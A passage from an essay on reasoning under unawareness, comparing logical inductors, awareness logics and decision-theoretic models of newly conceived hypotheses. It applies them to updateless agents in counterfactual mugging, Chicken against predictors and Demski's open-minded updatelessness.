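This repair would work badly for the food inspector. If she gave the hypothesis of contaminated strips a probability of 0.01, her five positive tests would not raise it, and she would still be 99 per cent sure that the kitchen was careless. Each further positive test would multiply the odds in favour of contaminated strips by five, so she would need three more before they became the more likely explanation. She could start the hypothesis at a higher probability because it explains the five tests so well, but if she did that for every new hypothesis, she would soon use up her reserve.

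The market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed has both features of the repair: it limits in advance what later traders can lose, and it gives them no credit for bets they would have won before joining. But Sterkenburg and de Heide's agent decides how much of the reserve to give each new hypothesis when she sees it, while in the market the amount depends on the trader's place on a list. She could give the Wrecker 0.10 on its merits, if that much was left. Her guarantee applies only if somebody eventually proposes the true hypothesis, whereas the market is guaranteed not to be exploited by any efficient trader even if no trader has a true theory.

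### Ratios on the reduction

If the reduction is right, Ruth doesn't need a separate rule for new hypotheses. Her prior already covered the Wrecker, so she should adopt the probabilities that prior gives.

If it gives the Matcher 0.54, the Calculator 0.36 and the Wrecker 0.10, the Matcher and the Calculator keep their old ratio of three to two, as reverse Bayesianism requires. If it instead gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the first two should have been equal all along, so she had miscalculated and the ratio ought to change.

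This handles Sam's case well. His prior always implied ten innocent visits, and he had counted only one. So the reduction gives him the reason to revise that Steele and Stefánsson found missing from the two-step reply. But a theorist could find a prior to fit any number Sam settled on, just as with Ruth's 0.10, so we can't tell from the reduction alone whether he corrected a mistake or made one.

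Wenmackers and Romeijn raise a related difficulty. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that when an old observation supports a new theory, scientists learn that the theory implies the observation. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this approach, but they point out that a recent version of it assumes that the theory and its relation to the observation already have probabilities, without explaining how they came to have them. The inspector could work out by logic alone that contaminated strips would produce five positive tests, but only after she had thought of contaminated strips.

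A logical inductor doesn't necessarily preserve old ratios either. Suppose traders with three quarters of the total weight value shares in the Matcher, the Calculator and the Wrecker at 60, 40 and 0 cents. A new trader has the other quarter, far more than a real latecomer would start with. It treats every apparent Calculator as a Wrecker, so it values the shares at 60, 0 and 40 cents. If the traders place orders as in the one-sentence market, prices settle at the weighted averages of 60, 30 and 10 cents. The Wrecker's 10 cents all came from the Calculator, so the ratio of Matcher to Calculator rose from 3:2 to 2:1. Another new trader might ignore the Wrecker and bet only that Calculators are more common than Matchers.

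The market therefore needs no special rule for new hypotheses. Evidence, proofs and new ideas all affect prices through the traders' orders, so a change like Sam's needs no separate explanation. But the criterion doesn't constrain any single day, so it gives Ruth no guidance in April. Her three probabilities must add up to 1, so she has to choose two of them by judgement, or only one if she can accept reverse Bayesianism in her case.

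## Suspecting that something is missing, in oneself or in others

Before the deckhand spoke, Ruth could have said that she was probably overlooking something, and kept some cash in reserve for it, even though she could not have named Wreckers. People often act on suspicions like this. Schipper borrows an example from Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, in which a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist may know of diseases the family doctor has never heard of.

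Under the requirement that Dekel and colleagues called KU introspection, the doctor can't know of any particular disease that she is unaware of it, but she can still know that there is some disease she is unaware of.

### Saying that there is something

To represent the doctor's belief, a logic must be able to express "there is a sentence that I am not aware of". Halpern and Rêgo added this to Fagin and Halpern's lists in 2009, but their first version did not allow the doctor to be unsure whether such a sentence exists. Suppose the language has ten basic claims and she is aware of nine. She knows which claims she is aware of, so she is aware of the same nine in every state she considers possible. The language has the same ten claims in every state, so she is missing one in all of them and is therefore certain that she is missing something. If she were aware of all ten, she would be certain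 that she was missing nothing.

In 2013 Halpern and Rêgo let the language vary from state to state. The doctor can now consider two states possible, one whose language has only her nine claims and one whose language also has a tenth. She doesn't know whether there is a tenth claim, and she can't say what it would be.

Someone can also know a little about what she is missing. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) describe a shopper who has read that quantum computers factor numbers faster than ordinary ones but has never heard of the qubit states they rely on. She has the concept of a quantum computer but not of the property that defines it. She can still know that some property separates quantum computers from ordinary ones, and reason about it. If she knows that this property, whatever it is, makes a machine expensive to run, she knows something about qubits without having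 thought of them.

This kind of knowledge can be useful in a contract. Suppose a buyer wants a certain computer only if it has a property Q. She and the seller are both aware of another property, P, but neither is aware of Q. She can't tell which of three cases she is in:

| Case | The computer has | A "quantum computer" is one with | Is this a quantum computer? | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
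| 1 | P and Q | both P and Q | yes | yes |
| 2 | P only | both P and Q | no | no |
| 3 | neither | neither P nor Q | yes | no |

If she were aware of Q, she could ask for a computer with Q. A contract to buy the machine if it is a quantum computer would oblige her to take it in case 3, where she doesn't want it, while a contract that also requires P would give her the machine only in case 1. Halpern and Piermont prove that two parties who are aware of the same things can always write a contract that both accept and that leaves no further gain from trade, as long as what they want depends only on properties and concepts they are aware of.

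The buyer managed this because she already had a concept connected to the missing property. Ruth had no such concept for the Wrecker, so the most she could have written into a contract was the catch-all, "some other kind of company".

Halpern and Piermont remark that partial awareness also makes sense if being aware of a claim means being able to compute whether it is true. Someone partially aware of a claim could then compute some aspects of it. For example, Ruth might have worked through only the fuel costs in her formula. So their logic, like Fagin and Halpern's lists, can represent both of Ruth's gaps, but it doesn't show whether they are the same kind of gap.

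### Learning from past surprises

Ruth also needs a reason for her suspicion. Grant and Quiggin argue in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2009) that she can get one from experience but not by deduction.

Each player in their games has her own model of the game, and she can picture the other players' models only as cut-down versions of hers. She is aware of every claim in her own model. "There is a claim that I am unaware of" is about a richer language, which she can't examine, so her model leaves it undecided. Grant and Quiggin prove that no player can believe it. (Halpern and Rêgo's doctor can, because the states she considers possible may contain words that she lacks.)

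But a player can look back at what she has overlooked before. Suppose Ruth was once surprised by a strike at the fuel depot, a possibility she had never considered. Before the strike, the claim "there is something I am unaware of" was true of her, though she could not have believed it. Grant and Quiggin say that history supports a claim if the player believes it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe it was false at any time. Other people's oversights can support the claim in a similar way. Ruth sees that her deckhands overlook things and knows of nobody who thinks of everything, so she has reason to think that she overlooks things too.

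But this claim can't fail the second half of the test, because a counterexample would require Ruth to believe that she was missing nothing on some past date, and she can never believe that in Grant and Quiggin's framework. A single surprise in her youth would therefore support her suspicion for life, exactly as much as a surprise every week would.

They ask only that Ruth treat a supported claim as possible, and the test may be good enough for that. But she has to decide how much cash to keep, so she needs to know how often surprises happen. If 4 of her last 20 summers brought something she had never considered, a sensible first guess would be a one in five chance that the next summer will too.

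### Choosing with an unknown outcome

The people in Karni and Vierø's original theory adjusted their beliefs after every discovery but never expected another one. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) lets them expect one by adding an outcome called "none of the above". With two acts and two known outcomes, there are now nine states instead of four, because each act can have any of three results. A person can fully describe four of these states, but in the other five, at least one act leads to something she can't yet describe. If she then discovers a third outcome, the four stay as they were and the five divide into twelve.

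Her choices reveal how likely she thinks a discovery is. She can bet $10 that one of the acts will have a result nobody has listed, and everyone can check whether she won. It is harder to find out how much she would like the unknown result itself. Nobody can promise her an unknown outcome in a state where nothing unknown turns up, so Karni and Vierø allow it as a prize only in the states where someone would discover it. This is enough to give it a value, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it.

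They illustrate this with a captain sailing from Spain to India. If he takes the familiar route around Africa, he will either arrive safely or sink. If he sails west, which nobody has tried, something else might happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 0.8 probability of reaching India by the familiar route. If he sails west, the probability is 0.5 that he reaches India, 0.3 that he sinks and 0.2 that something unknown happens. If arriving is worth 1 to him and sinking is worth 0, the familiar route is worth 0.8 and the western route is worth 0.5 plus 0.2 times the value of the unknown. He should sail west only if the unknown is worth more than 1.5 times as much as reaching India.

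After a discovery, the captain keeps the probability ratios among the states he could already describe and among those he couldn't, but he can move probability from one group to the other. Karni and Vierø say that finding unsuspected regions of the Earth left people with less to discover, while relativity and the structure of DNA made them think they were more ignorant than they had believed. Someone whose sense of ignorance never shrinks must think there will always be more to find, so she has to regard the world as infinite.

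*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends this approach to decisions over long periods. The 2014 theory covers only new outcomes and leaves the anticipation of new acts to future work. Ruth might need to anticipate both. The Wrecker is something that could happen to her, but next month she might also think of a new act, such as offering to run the two lines jointly.

The theory doesn't determine what probability a person should assign to a discovery, only what follows from the probability she does assign. She could base her initial estimate on her record of past surprises.

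### What an inductor can say about its own future

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express "some sentence priced at zero today will be priced at 10 cents or more on day 100", and traders can bet on it. The inductor doesn't need the quantifiers that Halpern and Rêgo had to add, because arithmetic already has quantifiers over numbers and one can number the sentences.

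The inductor can even name a sentence it is overlooking, which Ruth can't do. Traders can trade "sentence number 5,000 has a price of zero today" without trading sentence 5,000. If the inductor is unaware of the sentences that aren't traded, this violates KU introspection. But the violation is rather trivial, because the number is only a label, like the 40 bits that would have meant nothing to Ruth.

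An inductor could also learn how often surprises happen, just as it could learn to predict the yearly price rise in the example of the new ferry companies. This improves on Grant and Quiggin's test, which doesn't distinguish rare surprises from frequent ones.

No Expected Net Update also allows for the suspicion that something is missing. Suppose market prices treat it as certain that exactly one of 1,000 untraded sentences will rise to 10 cents and the rest will stay at zero, with each sentence equally likely to be the one that rises. Each should then cost about a hundredth of a cent. These prices imply a large move somewhere, but not in any particular sentence, which is very like suspecting that something is missing without being able to say what.

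However, a price can move without a new outcome or option appearing. It can jump just because the accountant has finished a calculation. Traders also start trading new sentences all the time, and many are trivial, such as "A and A". To express Ruth's suspicion, a trader would have to bet on something narrower, such as "a sentence that rules out both the Matcher and the Calculator, and costs nothing today, will cost 10 cents by June". Even this could come true without a new idea, because "The rival is neither a Matcher nor a Calculator" fits the description and is just the catch-all.

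The captain needs to know how good or bad the unknown would be as well as how likely it is. An inductor can estimate a quantity such as the profit from a voyage. If voyages into unfamiliar waters regularly turned out better than it had estimated, traders would push its estimates up until they included the average value of discoveries on such voyages. The captain could use these estimates to choose between two routes, though they wouldn't separate the value of the unknown from everything else. But the inductor would need a long series of similar voyages to learn from, and the captain is planning the first one.

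New options are harder to account for. An agent that used an inductor to choose would compare its estimates for the actions on its list. If Ruth is about to think of running the two lines jointly, the estimates for her present options need not change, because the new option isn't one of them. The inductor could at most forecast that the list will grow, and something else would have to work out how much a longer list is worth to her.

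### A sale in which both sides miss something

Two people can also be unaware of different things. The owner in the lattice model had thought of a lawsuit, which would take $20 off his $100 shares, but not of a new use for his product, which would add $20. In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's full example, the potential buyer has thought only of the new use. Each thinks there is a 50% chance of the event they have thought of.

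The owner therefore values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110. If the buyer offers $100, both expect to gain $10 a share. But the sale creates no value, so whatever one of them gains, the other loses. Someone aware of both events would value a share at $100.

This surprises economists because of a theorem about people who share a prior and are aware of everything. If such people are all certain that everyone is willing to trade, certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on, then none of them can expect to gain. The owner and the buyer do share a prior in a sense. The model assigns a probability of one quarter to each combination of lawsuit and new use, and each person's opinions match those probabilities for the possibilities that person is aware of. Schipper warns that "prior" is misleading here, since there was never an earlier time when the two were aware of everything.

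The deal also depends on what each believes about the other. The owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, and he can't imagine that she has anything else in mind. He therefore assumes that she values a share at exactly $100 and doesn't care whether she buys. She assumes the same about him.

This no longer holds if there is even a tiny tax. If the buyer must pay the government $1 a share, the owner will think the buyer should refuse, because she would be paying $101 for something she values at $100. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper prove in *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade* that people with a common prior can't have common certainty that everyone strictly prefers to trade, even if they are unaware of different things. So differences in awareness don't make every kind of behaviour possible.

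Grant and Quiggin would prevent the sale with a rule instead of a tax. The buyer believes that the owner is missing something that makes the deal bad for him. By symmetry, she should suspect that she is missing something that makes it bad for her. Grant and Quiggin propose that people adopt rules against any action that seems likely, on such inductive grounds, to have unforeseen bad consequences. The sale does not happen if either party follows such a rule.

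In this example the suspicion is correct, because each of them is missing something the other knows. As general advice, the rule seems too cautious. Almost any deal could go wrong in a way that one of the parties hasn't considered, but it could also turn out unexpectedly well. Induction supports both claims, and Grant and Quiggin's test doesn't weigh one against the other.

### When a price makes no sense

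Suppose the buyer makes her offer despite the tax. The owner now has evidence that she sees something he doesn't. In *Updating Awareness and Information Aggregation*, Galanis and Kotronis (2021) study traders who learn from such surprises.

In their example, an asset pays $1 if a company merges and nothing otherwise. There are three equally likely cases. The merger goes ahead in the first. It does not go ahead in the second, where the authorities arrest the chief executive before he can trade on inside information, or in the third, where he does trade on it. All the traders know what the asset would pay in each case, but not all of them have thought of the events involved.

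Call the two traders Ann and Bob, and suppose the merger is going ahead. Ann has thought of everything and has ruled out the second case. Bob has ruled out the third case but has never thought of insider trading. They take turns to announce a price:

1. A market maker with no information opens at 1/3.
2. Ann thinks the first and third cases equally likely, so she announces 1/2.
3. Bob is baffled. As he pictures the situation, Ann has no information and should have repeated 1/3. He looks for an explanation and thinks of insider trading. He now sees that her price means she has ruled out the second case. He had already ruled out the third, so he announces 1.
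4. Ann works out from Bob's price that the merger is going ahead, and she also announces 1.

The market pays each trader according to how much smaller the squared error of their announcement is than that of the previous one. Ann earns (2/3)² − (1/2)², or about 19 cents, and Bob earns 25 cents. A trader who cares only about the current round does best, on average, by announcing what they expect the asset to pay.

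Galanis and Kotronis prove that traders like these always eventually agree on a price. They assume that the traders care only about the current round, share a prior and would know what the asset pays if they pooled their information. They also assume that a baffled trader always finds an explanation, adds no more to his awareness than the explanation requires, and never rules out the truth. For the agreed price to be correct, the asset must meet a further condition, which roughly ensures that the traders can't all settle on the same wrong price. An asset that pays $1 in one state and nothing in the others meets this condition.

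They call the assumptions about awareness strong. If Bob could not explain Ann's price, he might dismiss it as a mistake and keep repeating his own, and the two might never agree. But the usual theory makes an even stronger assumption, that everyone is aware of everything from the start.

They also prove that a trader's awareness grows only when he becomes aware of something that the trader who just announced a price already had in mind. Under a mild extra condition, he becomes aware of nothing else, so the two traders' combined awareness stays the same. The market can pass an idea from Ann to Bob, but it can't produce one that neither of them had. Ruth got the Wrecker from a deckhand who already knew about the grudge. If nobody in the harbour had thought of such a company, she couldn't have learned about it from any price there.

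None of the ideas Bob started with could explain 1/2, so by reasoning from them he could learn only that he was missing something. A defender of the reduction might reply that he still made his discovery by reasoning, since he asked what could explain 1/2 and found the answer. But Galanis and Kotronis assume that he finds it. They move him to the smallest richer vocabulary in which Ann's price makes sense, without describing how he gets there.

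### Two people or one market

Logical induction almost reverses this arrangement. Its traders are strategies on a list, and the prices they produce are the beliefs of a single reasoner. Trader 20 can start trading a sentence about Wreckers on day 20 even if no earlier trader has, so new topics don't have to come from somebody who already had them in mind. But the traders' strategies don't need to include any explanation of the prices or of why others are buying or selling.

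The sale of the firm puzzled economists, but it would be routine for an inductor, which sets its prices every day by balancing such trades. Its prices lie between zero and $1, so let $1 stand for $200 a share. At a price of p, a trader with the owner's opinion orders 0.45 − p shares, and one with the buyer's opinion orders 0.55 − p. If the two have equal weight, their orders cancel at 50 cents, or $100 a share, with the first selling and the second buying.

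Here the price matches the value that someone aware of both events would give, but only because the two events change the value by the same amount. Suppose the new use would add $40 instead of $20. The buyer's trader then values a share at $120, the owner's still values it at $90, and the price settles at $105. Someone aware of both events would start at $100, subtract $10 for the lawsuit and add $20 for the new use, which makes $110. The price differs because it averages the two traders' valuations instead of adding the effects of both events. Over many such sales, a trader that accounted for both events would make money and correct the price, but this firm is for sale only once.

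A defender of the reduction can reply that the owner and the buyer could each have an inductor, since a single inductor was never meant to represent two people. Their prices could then differ, and the owner's inductor might not yet be trading any sentence about a new use. Each inductor could price sentences about the other's prices, because the other is also a program. An offer would reach each of them as an observation, like the news from the harbour.

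This seems the right way to start, but we would still have to rebuild most of the economists' results. Their theorems about trade and agreement assume a common prior. Two inductors that list their traders in different orders can settle on different final prices, so they could receive all the same evidence and still never agree. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems for one inductor at a time, so those theorems don't establish when two inductors would accept a deal.

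The owner's inductor would also need something like Bob's response to a baffling price. Its list of strategies might well include one that looks for the smallest new idea that explains a strange offer. But if that strategy came late on the list, it would have almost no money, and the criterion doesn't guarantee that it would affect the price before the owner had to sign.

Finally, someone would have to define when one inductor is unaware of what the other has in mind, since a price of zero isn't enough to establish it. The buyer would want to know whether the owner is unaware of the new use or has considered and dismissed it, because in the second case the owner may have a good reason.

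## What the choice of model changes for an agent that acts on its prior

A poor prior does limited harm to an agent that updates, because evidence can correct it. It can do more harm to an updateless agent, which keeps following the policy that was best according to its prior even after learning more. Whether a newly conceived hypothesis was already in the prior therefore makes a practical difference for such an agent.

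### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows why anyone would want to be updateless. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

Someone who updates on the toss will refuse, because paying now would lose her $100 and gain her nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0, so she would have signed a contract that forced her to pay. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it still judges the policy by the probabilities it had before the toss.

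If the prior probability of heads is h, the expected value of paying is 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars, which is positive when h is greater than 1/101. So an updateless agent that sees the coin land tails still has to know whether its prior for heads was above about 1 per cent. An agent that updates refuses either way, so it doesn't need to know its prior.

Omega can also use a remote digit of pi instead of a coin, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so paying is again worth $4,950. If the agent is updateless about logic as well as about what it observes, it will pay even after working out that the digit is odd. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines Omega coming back every week forever and using the same digit each time. The updateless agent pays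 every week, and Demski expects many people to feel at some point that it is wasting money on a world that was never real.

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, points out that an agent that is updateless about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever because its prior was wrong about mathematics.

### Alice and the predictor who always dares

Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken to show how a missing hypothesis can affect an updateless agent. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent is a predictor who moves first, having foreseen exactly how she will respond to either move. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

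At first, Alice has thought only of a "normal" predictor, who swerves if she will dare regardless and dares if she would swerve in response. Always daring therefore gets her 0, while swerving whenever the predictor dares gets her −1. Alice is updateless, so she chooses always to dare. An agent that updates gets −1 against this predictor. When the agent sees the predictor dare, it swerves to lose 1 rather than 10, and the predictor dares because it foresaw this.

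Then the predictor dares against Alice, which she had thought impossible. This makes her think of a "crazy" predictor, one that dares whatever she is going to do. Such a predictor need not be irrational. Macé and colleagues suggest that it might have committed itself to a principle of fairness she has never considered. Ruth would be in a similar position if she had resolved to match every fare cut, to deter sensible rivals from starting a fare war, and then met a Wrecker.

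Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10. The policy is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds will dare and she gets −1 for certain. So she should swerve if p exceeds 1/10.

Here p is Alice's probability that the predictor is crazy, before she saw its move. A normal predictor never dares against someone who always dares, so if she had updated on the move, she would now be sure that the predictor was crazy. Suppose p should have been 0.04. Always daring is then worth −0.4, which is better than −1, so an updateless Alice should dare even after seeing the predictor dare, and crash. That is hard to accept, but the same reasoning has her pay Omega after tails. An agent that updates would swerve whether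 p was 0.04 or 0.4.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores its new idea and carries on with its old plan. If Alice is closed-minded, she dares. If she now thinks the two kinds of predictor should have started out equally likely, then by that standard her plan is worth −5, and she could have had −1. Closed-mindedness also doesn't always determine what an agent should do, because its plan may include a move that a newly discovered rule of the game forbids.

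An *open-minded* updateless agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have started with, then follows the best policy still available. When p is one half, open-minded Alice swerves.

The agent can be exploited. A normal predictor who foresees her reaction can dare just to make her think of the crazy predictor, and she will then swerve. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback because she would also have chosen to swerve if she had thought of both kinds of predictor from the start.

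### The same game on the reduction

If the reduction is right, Alice's prior already implied a value for p, and she only has to work it out. But if her beliefs come from a logical inductor, we first have to decide which of its prices count as her prior.

Suppose her prior is the inductor's belief state on day 5, when no trader had yet traded "the predictor is crazy". An unpriced sentence counts as priced at zero, so p is 0. Always daring is worth −10 × 0 = 0 and swerving is worth −1, so she dares, just as the closed-minded agent does. The price may have risen to 20 cents by day 100, but that makes no difference to an agent that takes its policy from its day-5 beliefs.

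Suppose instead that Alice uses the probability that her prior always implied, according to her latest calculation. On day 100 that is 0.2, so always daring is worth −2 and she swerves. If the calculation had given 0.04, always daring would have been worth −0.4 and she would have dared. An open-minded agent that chose the same value for p would act as Alice does in both cases. However, Alice has to leave the predictor's move out of the calculation. If the inductor also takes it in, its price for "the predictor is crazy" may be close to $1, and she will be acting on her updated beliefs again.

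Her prior might also be the final prices that the inductor approaches but never reaches. She can't compute these. A price of 12 cents today might end up at 3 cents or at 30, so she can't find out whether the final price is above or below 1/10.

| What counts as Alice's prior | p | Value of always daring | Value of swerving when the predictor dares | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief state on day 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | dares |
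| Her latest calculation, on day 100 | 0.2 | −2 | −1 | swerves |
| The final prices | unknown | unknown | −1 | can't tell |

The final prices would be a strange prior for an updateless agent, even if she had them. They already include the result of every computation, so if the digit is odd, they give "the digit is even" a probability of 0. An agent that used them as its prior would never pay Omega when the digit is odd.

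The reduction therefore doesn't settle whether Alice should be open-minded. It replaces that question with the question of how much computation may inform the prior she acts on.

A prior from one day may not suit every problem. Suppose the price of "the digit is even" stays at 50 cents until day 100, when traders work out that the digit is odd, and "the predictor is crazy" first gets a price, 20 cents, on day 200. If Alice takes her prior from day 50, she pays Omega, as an updateless agent wants to, but she also dares against a predictor who may be crazy. If she takes it from day 300, she swerves but refuses to pay Omega. There is no day whose prior would lead her to both pay and swerve.

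On the rival view, thinking of a new kind of predictor and computing a digit are different events, so the agent could revise her prior for the new idea and leave her probability for the digit at one half. A defender of the reduction could also let her decide case by case which computations to include. But she would need a way to tell computations that introduce a hypothesis from those that answer a question she already had, and the reduction treats both as the same kind of learning.

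### Updating on computations only

The discussion of Macé and colleagues' proposal raised a similar difficulty. They were partly responding to an essay on commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their opponents do. Its author objected that acting on a reconstructed prior solves the problem only for empirical evidence, and that the same problem returns for logical evidence. Macé and colleagues replied that nobody knows how to assign logical priors, but that every decision theory relying on them has this problem. This reply is reasonable if awareness growth and logical learning are different. But if the reduction is right, every new hypothesis is logical evidence, so they can't leave the problem for later.

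A commenter in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed solving this by having the agent update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays Omega when Omega flips a real coin. It loses money when Omega uses a digit of pi instead, but the commenter doubted that such cases would be common.

This rule suits the reduction very well, because if conceiving of the crazy predictor is a computation, an agent that updates on computations is automatically open-minded. Soto objected that there may be no sharp line between computations and observations, and that even if there is one, other agents may gain by exploiting those who update on logic. He thinks bargaining could create situations like the one with the digit much more often than the strangeness of the story suggests.

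Alice's case also shows how hard it would be to separate a new idea from the observation that prompted it. She thought of the crazy predictor because she saw the predictor dare, just as Ruth thought of the Wrecker because a deckhand mentioned a grudge. To follow the rule, Alice has to keep the idea and discard the observation.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a different compromise. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which is a program that can consult the same inductor after it has run for much longer. If the short run ends before anyone could compute the digit, the agent pays Omega.

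But the agent has to stop the short run at the right point. The prices by then must be sensible enough for choosing a good policy, but they must not yet reflect the facts the agent wants to stay updateless about. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing the stopping point. *Predictable Exploration* describes much the same method and asks which is the earliest stage that we would be willing to give any power. Unawareness adds another problem, because some relevant sentences may be so long that no trader has traded them yet.

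### Thin logical priors

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen looks for a prior that would avoid this choice. An agent that doesn't know whether a digit is odd or even has to plan for both possibilities. After it computes the digit, it may stop caring what would have happened in the other case. Its earlier and later selves then have different goals, even though its tastes haven't changed, so the earlier self has a reason to restrict what the later self can do.

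Benson-Tilsen asks for a *thin* logical prior, one that an agent could compute and use to choose policies, and that would not take in more logical facts as it was computed more precisely. The prior could contain some mathematics from the start, because only facts learned later bring the two selves into conflict. It would also have to meet two requirements that are in tension with thinness, a problem he expresses by asking, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" The prior must contain a good deal of information about what different policies would lead to, and it must let the agent benefit from computations it has not yet done.

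A prior that only has to be small is easy to make. The agent computes a finite belief state once, such as Alice's on day 5, and uses it to choose which computations to run and what to do with the results. This agent has no conflict with its later self, but all we can say about its behaviour is that it does whatever looked best when it computed that belief state.

A logical inductor isn't thin either. It prices "this binary digit of pi is 1" at around 50 cents until its traders work out the digit, when the price moves close to $0 or $1. Such facts are learned "behind the scenes", as Benson-Tilsen puts it, which makes them hard to remove. Once the computation has returned 0, we can't use the market to get a sensible estimate of what its prices would have been if the result had been 1.

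*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that turned out to be updateless about which logical theory was true of its world, but not about the results of computations.

A thin prior would be very close to what the reduction needs. One version is a probability distribution over every set of results that computations might have. It would include any hypothesis a program can express from the start, and thinking for longer would not change it. Alice could calculate p and still pay Omega for the digit.

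In 2025, Wyeth was still only hoping for a prior that would make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent had become clever. Demski had written in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* in 2019 that nobody had found anything like this.

### Learning which prior to use

Demski's 2024 essay defends open-mindedness without assuming that the agent already has the right prior. He imagines that we know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI to pursue it, so we only have to give it a prior. The natural choice is our own, but we don't know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which is correct. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster by the standards of the correct one, we want the AI to drop the wrong candidate when it finds out, rather than give it half the weight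 forever.

Demski then applies the same argument to us. We are also still working out which prior to use, so we shouldn't bind ourselves to our current one. This supports open-minded Alice but not the reduction, because her old prior need not have implied the better one.

An imaginary Bayesian critic in the essay replies that Alice can treat her future beliefs as one more thing to be uncertain about. Her present prior could specify how to act on each set of beliefs she might come to have, so she would never need to replace it. Demski answers that her present beliefs may not be able to represent her later ones. Even if she will price only ten sentences tomorrow, in whole cents, today's prior would have to cover all 101¹⁰ possible price lists. If her awareness grows, tomorrow's list may also contain sentences she can't write down today.

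A very broad prior might avoid this problem, but it can prevent an updateless agent from learning. In Demski's Lizard World example, your prior gives some probability to ending up on a planet of lizards, who will reward you if your policy is one that an updating agent would follow. You actually live on Earth, where Omega asks you for $100.

Suppose the prior probability of Lizard World is one in 1,000, and the lizards' reward is worth $5 million. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945. A policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × $5 million, or $5,000. So you refuse, and you would refuse after fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard. An agent that updates would have forgotten about the lizards on its first day. (It would refuse Omega too, but only because the coin landed tails.)

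Demski suggests a principle under which an updateless agent would eventually take its observations into account. It would act on a prior that includes its older observations but not its recent ones, and the cut-off date would keep moving forward. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski isn't sure rationality requires this. He uses the principle to show that people who apply updateless decision theory usually assume the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces, although the theory may prevent it from learning that.

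The imaginary Bayesian objects that an updateless agent gives up money on Earth only when it has a good reason, such as the lizards' reward. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good reason. The Bayesian also warns that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched such results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

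### Objections to Demski's defence

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, commented that an ordinary Bayesian has much the same problem. She might think it likely that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai thought that a reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability, and that finding out what a reasonable prior contains is a job for philosophy, not a kind of learning.

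Demski agreed that the two problems are close, but thought the updateless agent was worse off. The Bayesian can lower her probability for the god as evidence comes in, and her teachers can correct her estimates, but the updateless agent keeps giving the lizards the weight they had in its prior. A low prior probability may not fix this, since one in 1,000 was enough to stop you paying Omega when the reward was large. Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior might also contain lizards who reward the opposite policy. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, though he didn't expect the rewards to cancel out exactly.

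If Dai is right, the reduction has another problem. Deciding that the crazy predictor *should* have had a prior of 0.2 would be a philosophical judgement, which would count as computation only if Alice already had a rule for making such judgements.

Soto objected that no kind of update is safe in general. Demski wants to update on which prior is right while staying updateless about other things. But someone could punish an agent for that update, just as a normal predictor can take advantage of Alice when she thinks of the crazy predictor. Soto concluded that we should stop looking for a general rule and study which updates are safe in the actual world.

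Demski was willing to assume that nobody hands out such punishments, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly if somebody did. He also thought an agent could get part of the benefit of each approach by paying Omega only some of the time. Suppose you have $500, and Omega will make its offer five times on the same coin. You choose the policy that maximizes the product of your wealth after heads and your wealth after tails, rather than their average, as if your two possible selves had bargained over it. Paying once gives $10,500 × $400, or 4.2 million. Paying twice gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million, and paying three times gives slightly less, 6.1 million, so you pay twice. This didn't persuade Soto, because you must still choose between paying and not paying on each occasion.

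The commenter cousin_it doubted that Demski's AI needed to revise its prior. An ordinary updateless agent might face two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, where a long computation can show which is which. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens the one with $100. If it doesn't, it leaves both shut, because opening one at random would cost it $4,950 on average. The agent follows a policy of acting on the computation's result, and its prior never changes.

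Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis's values apply to its own world. He imagined an AI that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are truly valuable, gives each a probability of one half, and will find out which is right. Making rainbows is worth 100 in the world where rainbows are valuable, and making puppies is worth 90 in the world where puppies are. The best policy is to find out which is valuable and make that.

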